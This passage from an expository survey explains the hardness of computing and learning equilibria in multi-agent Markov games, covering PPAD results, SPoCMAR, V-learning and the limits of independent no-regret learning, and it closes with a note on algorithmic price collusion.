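The conjecture was open in 2022, but OpenAI published a proof in a preprint dated September 25, 2026, as Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD", where "quasilinear" means that the circuit is only slightly larger than the problem it encodes. The theorem proves the original form of the conjecture, which implies the weaker form that Daskalakis and colleagues assumed. Constant-error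 hardness therefore holds for non-perfect equilibria as well, assuming only that PPAD is hard.

Some papers from October 2026 still assume the conjecture. Panageas and colleagues assume it to prove a result on markets that assign goods without money, and *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) assumes it for one of its main theorems.

### A concurrent proof with many players

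Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, independently proved that stationary Nash equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute in turn-based games, and noted that the same follows for stationary CCEs. In their construction, a different player controls each state, so the number of players grows with the game. They normally use "equilibrium" to mean one whose error shrinks polynomially as the game grows. The theorems of Daskalakis and colleagues are stronger in both respects, since they show hardness with only two players and, for perfect equilibria, even with a constant error.

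Jin and colleagues also proved that finding a stationary Nash equilibrium of a discounted Markov game is in PPAD, so it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. This was not obvious, because a player's value is not a concave function of their policy, and general games with this feature belong to a class that researchers suspect is harder than PPAD. The proof relies on a special property of Markov games. If a player changes their policy in only one state, their value moves steadily in one direction, at a rate that stays between fixed bounds.

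Their paper also shows that the difficulty comes from requiring the policy to be stationary. If policies may vary with the step, a Nash equilibrium of a turn-based game can be found in polynomial time, provided the discount factor is not too close to 1. The method works backwards from a distant final step. At each earlier step, the controller of each state picks the best action given what will happen later. In the circuit with x = 1 − x, this unrolls the loop, so that the number at one step depends only on the number at the next. A stationary policy must use the same number at every step, which closes the loop again.

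### What the theorems leave open

The proof uses worst-case games that encode circuits, with rewards arranged so that players' incentives depend on one another in cycles. A game that models traffic or trading may have nothing like this structure, and a method with no general guarantee may still solve it.

The error in the theorems is also very small, although the paper does not give a value. One step of the proof converts an equilibrium with error ε into one where every action a player uses is within 6√(ε/(1 − γ)) of the best. With γ = 1/2, reducing this gap to 0.1 requires an ε of about 0.00014. In the averaging gadget above, discounting shrinks A's incentive to a quarter of the difference between the two numbers, so computing the average to within about 0.1 would require an ε of about 0.000009, in a game where rewards range from −1 to 1. The proof therefore does not exclude an efficient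 algorithm with an error of, say, 0.01. The circuit problem becomes easier when larger errors are allowed, and *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* gives an efficient algorithm for an error of 1/6.

Finally, these hardness results depend on the unproved assumption that PPAD has no efficient algorithm. Proving it would also settle P versus NP, because solutions to PPAD problems are easy to check and would therefore be easy to find if P equalled NP. P versus NP was still open on November 4, 2026, when Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Fortnow also mentions an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. That algorithm does not make PPAD easy, since it would have settled P versus NP if it ran in polynomial time, but it does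 show that widely held beliefs about hardness can be wrong.

### Games that are easier to solve

Some general-sum Markov games have enough structure to avoid the hardness results, at least in part. Jin and colleagues give the simplest example. In their hard games, each player receives rewards in at most four states, including the one they control. If each player instead receives rewards only in a single state that they control, and those rewards always have the same sign, then an equilibrium without randomization exists, and players who repeatedly switch to approximate best responses reach it in polynomial time. The averaging gadget cannot exist in such a game because it rewards A for what happens in states that other players control.

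**Markov potential games.** These games have a single function Φ such that whenever one player changes policy, that player's value and Φ change by the same amount. The drivers' crossing is a one-state example, with Φ equal to 1 if exactly one driver goes, 0 if both yield and −9 if both go. A driver who stops yielding while the other goes loses 10, and Φ also falls by 10. Games in which all players receive the same rewards are also Markov potential games.

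Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues proved in 2021 that independent policy gradient learners reach an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of a Markov potential game in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε. Each player's gradient is also a gradient of the potential function Φ, so the players are all trying to increase the same function, and none has to learn more slowly than the others. The bound grows if the starting distribution rarely covers states that matter, much as it does with C_G in the 2020 theorem. A Markov game may not be a Markov potential game even if the one-shot game in each state has a potential, because a change of policy affects which states come up later.

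In an adversarial team game, several players with identical rewards face one adversary, whose gain is their loss. Fivos Kalogiannis and colleagues proved in 2022 that an ε-approximate stationary Nash equilibrium of such a game can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε. Each team member follows its own policy gradient while the adversary best-responds, and a linear program then finds a suitable policy for the adversary. The procedure loosely resembles the two-timescale rule, with the team as the slow learner.

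Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues proved in 2025 that finding a Nash equilibrium is CLS-complete even in a one-shot game with two teammates and one adversary. CLS is a class inside PPAD that also has no known efficient algorithm. An algorithm for these games therefore probably cannot run in time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy, whereas linear programming can for two-player zero-sum games.

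In a zero-sum polymatrix game, players interact in pairs and the payoffs of all players sum to zero. Yang Cai, Ozan Candogan, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved that in one-shot games of this kind, if each player independently plays their own part of a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), the result is a Nash equilibrium. In 2023, Kalogiannis and Ioannis Panageas extended this to Markov games in which a single player controls the transitions in each state. Their efficient method produces nonstationary policies, which vary with the step.

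Stationary policies are harder to find even here. In 2023, Chanwoo Park, Kaiqing Zhang and Asuman Ozdaglar studied a closely related class, zero-sum Markov games with networked separable interactions. They proved that approximate stationary CCEs in these games are PPAD-hard to compute unless the network is a star, in which all the other players interact only with one central player.

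## Learning policies that vary with the step, and the limits of independence

Stationary equilibria are hard to compute because a policy must use the same probabilities each time a state recurs. If the probabilities may also depend on the step number, a CCE of a known game is easy to find. Learning such a CCE in an unknown game is harder. In 2022, Daskalakis and colleagues gave the first method for doing this that doesn't require resources exponential in the number of players.

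### Working backwards in a known game

The backward method for turn-based games also works here, except that each state now requires solving a one-shot game instead of picking one player's best action. The method first cuts the game off after H = log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 23 steps. Later steps carry less than 9 per cent of the total weight, so the players can act at random from then on.

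At step 23, only the immediate reward matters, so each state is a one-shot game and linear programming finds a CCE of it. This gives every player a value for every state at step 23. At step 22, the payoff of a joint action is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, which is already known, so each state is again a one-shot game. With 10 states, working back to step 1 means solving 230 such games.

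The result is a CCE by backward induction. No player can gain by deviating at the last step. At the step before, a deviating player can get at most the value already computed for the last step, and the CCE condition at the current step rules out a gain there too. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to step 1.

### Exploring an unknown game

Learning agents can find out the rewards and transitions only by playing. One approach is to estimate the whole game and then solve it, but this requires trying every joint action in every state. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players, so thirty players with two actions each have 2^30, or about 10^9, joint actions. Researchers call this growth the curse of multi-agents.

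The curse is unavoidable for Nash equilibria in the worst case. Ziang Song, Song Mei and Yu Bai note in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) that learning one can take exponentially many samples in the number of players, even in a one-step game. CCEs of one-step games avoid this problem because each player can run a no-regret algorithm over their own two actions and ignore the joint actions.

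When a game has several states, the players must also explore to learn which ones they can reach. Daskalakis and colleagues give the example of a state that the players reach at step 2 only if they choose one particular joint action at step 1. With 30 players, finding that state by trial and error takes on the order of 10^9 episodes, so no algorithm can efficiently discover every reachable state.

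A CCE, however, requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone, and a lone player can reach the hidden state only if the other 29 are already choosing the right actions. States that no single deviation can reach don't affect whether a policy is a CCE.

### How SPoCMAR works

Daskalakis and colleagues call their algorithm SPoCMAR, for "Stage-based Policy Cover for Multi-Agent Learning with Rmax". Rmax is a single-agent method that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002. It treats unfamiliar states as if they gave the highest possible reward, which leads the agent to explore them. A policy cover is a stored collection of policies that together reach all the states found so far.

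SPoCMAR also relies on bandit algorithms, which are no-regret methods that learn only from the reward of the action they chose. It runs in stages, each of which goes as follows:

1. Start at the last step, H, and work back to step 1. At each step h, every player sets up a fresh bandit algorithm in every state, which chooses among that player's own actions.
2. For each stored policy, and for a policy of uniformly random play, the players run K episodes. They follow the policy until step h and then take the actions their bandit algorithms choose.
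3. Each bandit algorithm receives the immediate reward plus the player's estimated value of the next state. If the cover does not yet include a route to the current state at step h, the algorithm instead receives the largest total reward that could still be possible.
4. The record of play at each state becomes the joint policy there: pick a past visit at random and repeat what everyone did. The average return over those visits gives the value estimates for step h − 1.
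5. After step 1, the players run the complete policy to measure how often it reaches each state at each step. If it reaches a new combination of state and step with an estimated probability of at least ε/(16SH²), they store it as a route to that combination and begin another stage. Otherwise they stop and output it.

There are only SH combinations of state and step, and every stage except the last adds at least one of them to the cover, so the process must end.

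The proof that the output is an approximate CCE uses an optimistic copy of the game, in which every combination outside the cover leads to the maximum reward forever. The no-regret guarantees make the final policy an approximate CCE of this copy. The copy never understates a reward, so a deviation is worth at least as much there as in the real game. The final policy is worth almost the same in both, because the process stops only when the policy rarely leaves the cover. Since no deviation gains much in the copy, none gains much in the real game. If a player could easily leave the cover by deviating alone, the inflated rewards outside it would have led that player's bandit algorithms to go there.

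### The cost, and what later methods saved

Theorem 4.2 states that, with high probability, SPoCMAR finds a CCE up to error ε within

O( H^10 · S^3 · maxᵢ Aᵢ / ε^3 )

episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where Aᵢ is the number of actions of player i. The exponents come from multiplying several requirements. A bandit algorithm needs on the order of H^6 · maxᵢ Aᵢ/ε² visits to a state. A stored policy may reach that state only with a probability of about ε/(SH²), which raises the number of episodes per stored policy to H^8 · S · maxᵢ Aᵢ/ε³. There can be about S stored policies for each of H steps, in each of up to SH stages, and this contributes the remaining factor of H²S².

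The bound depends on the size of the largest single action set instead of the joint one because each bandit algorithm chooses only among its own player's actions, and its guarantee holds whatever the other players do. All the players also learn from the same episodes. The number of players, m, does not appear in the bound. The 2022 preprint describes the number of samples as linear in m, and the version published at COLT in 2023 calls it polynomial, but the proof suggests slower growth, because requiring its estimates to be accurate for all players at once should add only a factor of about log m.

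V-learning, which three groups developed in 2021, is a simpler way to avoid the curse of multi-agents. In the version Chi Jin and colleagues describe in *V-Learning* (2021), each player keeps a value estimate and a bandit algorithm for every state and step, and updates both whenever play reaches that state at that step. A bonus for rarely visited states encourages exploration. The players learn all the steps at the same time, without stages or stored routes.

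The drawback is that the resulting policy is not Markov. The policies at later steps keep changing while the players are still learning the earlier ones, so the players can't simply average what they did in each state. To play the equilibrium, they use shared random numbers to pick a past moment in the learning process, and the moment they pick at each step depends on those they picked at earlier steps. SPoCMAR avoids this by settling the later steps first, but it needs many more samples.

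Daskalakis and colleagues singled out the factor 1/ε³ as worth improving to 1/ε², and suspected that this would take new exploration techniques. The improvement came within a year. Cui, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*, reduced the bound to H^6 · S² · maxᵢ Aᵢ/ε², still with Markov policies, and a second group obtained a similar result independently. (Kaiqing Zhang is an author of both this paper and the SPoCMAR one.)

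The table compares these bounds for a game with 10 states, 23 steps, two actions per player and ε = 0.1. It omits constants and logarithmic factors, and A stands for maxᵢ Aᵢ. The 2021 method by Qinghua Liu and colleagues is the one that estimates the whole game.

| Method | Policy | Bound on episodes | 30 players | 60 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | Markov | H^4 S² · (product of all Aᵢ) / ε² | 3 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^27 |
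| V-learning, 2021 | not Markov | H^5 S A / ε² | 10^10 | 10^10 |
| SPoCMAR, 2022 | Markov | H^10 S³ A / ε³ | 8 × 10^19 | 8 × 10^19 |
| Cui and colleagues, 2023 | Markov | H^6 S² A / ε² | 3 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^12 |

In this example, SPoCMAR's bound is worse than the exponential one with 30 players and becomes better only from 35. SPoCMAR was important because it showed that Markov policies can be learned in a polynomial number of episodes. The 2023 method is better in every case shown, but 3 × 10^12 episodes is still far too many for a game with 10 states.

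All these bounds grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for a game like Go, with up to 3^361 board positions. Cui and colleagues also study games in which each agent describes its situation with d numerical features, and its expected future reward is a linear function of those features. Their algorithm needs about m^4 · H^10 · d^4/ε^4 episodes, regardless of the number of states. With 30 players, 20 features, 23 steps and ε = 0.1, it needs roughly 5 × 10^28 episodes. The algorithm keeps a set of past policies and replays them to collect fresh data, because old data becomes misleading once the other agents have changed their behaviour.

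Other researchers set exploration aside and study how fast the error falls. Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, proved that if all players run the same optimistic no-regret algorithm, the error after T iterations is of order log T/T, improving on the previous best of (log T)^5/T. Ignoring other factors, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 650 iterations at the new rate and about 280 million at the old one. But each player needs an oracle, which agents that learn from experience don't have, to give the expected reward and next-state probabilities of any of their actions under the others' current policies.

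### What "decentralized" means

Daskalakis and colleagues first called SPoCMAR "nearly decentralized" but dropped "nearly" in the COLT version. During learning, the agents see only what independent learners see and never communicate, but they do need a common string of random bits.

The agents use the shared random string to choose which past visit to repeat. Suppose play has reached a certain state eight times at step 5, and each agent has stored its own action from each visit. Three shared random bits pick one of the eight visits, and every agent repeats what it did then. This reproduces the joint action from that visit, although no agent knows what the others are doing. The agents also need no messages to decide when to stop, because they all see the same states and so calculate the same visit frequencies.

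V-learning uses shared randomness only after learning, to play the policy it has found. SPoCMAR also needs it throughout learning, because the players must replay earlier joint policies to return to the states they have discovered.

The agents must also know in advance the number of players, the states, everyone's action sets, the horizon, the target error and the allowed probability of failure. They must all run the same algorithm in step, and the theorem gives an agent no guarantee if the other agents run something else. This makes the method better suited to a fleet of robots from one manufacturer than to trading programs from rival firms. SPoCMAR would not count as independent learning under the 2020 definition, which limits each player's memory to a constant number of past episodes.

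### Why independent no-regret learning fails

In one-shot games, none of this coordination is necessary. If each player runs a no-regret algorithm, the record of play approaches a CCE. In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) proved that no efficient algorithm for Markov games gives every agent vanishing regret per episode when all of them run it independently.

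The result depends on which deviations count towards regret. Remembering the history doesn't help an agent against one fixed Markov policy. But regret covers the whole run, and the other agents' policies change from episode to episode, so the history can reveal which policy they are using.

For example, suppose the two drivers meet twice per episode, and the second driver always goes in half of the episodes and always yields in the other half. The first driver's best Markov policy is always to yield, which earns 0. A driver who remembers the first meeting can yield there, then go at the second if the other driver yielded at the first. This earns 0.5 per episode on average. A driver who always yields therefore has no regret against Markov policies but a regret of 0.5 per episode against history-dependent ones.

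Foster and colleagues proved three versions of the result, all of which count history-dependent deviations:

- If PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, no efficient algorithm achieves vanishing regret for both players in all two-player games when the players use Markov policies.
- With three players, the same holds even if the agents' own policies can depend on history. This needs the slightly stronger assumption that randomized algorithms can't solve PPAD problems efficiently either.
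- If the game is unknown, any algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in the number of players. This version requires no unproved assumption.

The first two hold even if the algorithm knows the game, and all three apply to a central controller that chooses everyone's policies, as long as the players randomize independently within each episode.

The proof turns a one-shot game into a Markov game in which the players play it many times per episode. T episodes of independent learning produce a mixture of T joint policies, in each of which the players randomize independently. By watching the others' moves, a deviating player can learn to predict them almost as well as someone who knew which of the T policies was in use. The number of moves this takes grows only with log T. From then on, the deviator is in effect facing opponents who randomize independently, so the correlation in the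 mixture no longer limits what the deviator can gain. If this deviator still can't gain, some of the play must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, so an efficient learning algorithm would also find Nash equilibria efficiently.

V-learning and SPoCMAR do not contradict this. Their final policies withstand history-dependent deviations because the players draw new shared random numbers as the episode proceeds, so watching earlier moves doesn't reveal later ones. Such a policy would generally need exponentially many components if it were written as a mixture of policies with independent randomization. Neither algorithm guarantees vanishing regret during learning. It had been an open question whether V-learning does, and the first result shows that it doesn't if PPAD is hard.

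Liad Erez and colleagues obtained vanishing regret in 2022 by counting only deviations to fixed Markov policies. They also assumed that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability, which removes most of the difficulty of exploration. Their method needs on the order of 1/ε^9 episodes.

Games in which one player controls all the transitions are another partial exception. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, note that efficient no-regret learning is possible in these games if only stationary deviations count. The other players can't affect how often each state comes up, so their values are linear in their own policies. The controlling player's value is linear in the frequencies of states and actions. After learning, a random number drawn once at the start determines which past round's stationary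 policies everyone uses. Computing an equilibrium that is instead a single stationary joint policy, with new randomness at each step, is PPAD-complete even in these games.

Golowich worked on both the positive and the negative results, but he emphasized the negative ones when discussing his dissertation in his 2026 interview with Scallan. One of his main conclusions about multi-agent reinforcement learning was that several tasks that are feasible in repeated one-shot games become intractable when the environment changes. He also observed that much recent theory addresses the number of interactions needed to learn a good policy but not the computation, which is often the bottleneck.

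### Equilibria that are bad for others

Even an equilibrium that suits the players can be bad for others, such as the buyers in a market like the one in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, where algorithms set the prices.

Suppose two sellers each earn 3 per round if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, that seller earns 4 and the other earns 0. When the game has a fixed last round, backward induction leads to low prices throughout, because undercutting is more profitable in the last round and therefore in every earlier one. But if the game has no fixed end and policies can depend on history, both sellers can charge the high price and switch to the low one forever if either undercuts. With a discount factor of at least 1/3, neither gains by undercutting, so this is also an equilibrium, with higher prices for buyers.

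High prices of this kind are hard to police even when the algorithms are simple, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025). Regulators have traditionally looked for explicit agreements between sellers, but programs that only adjust prices in response to market data may never make one.
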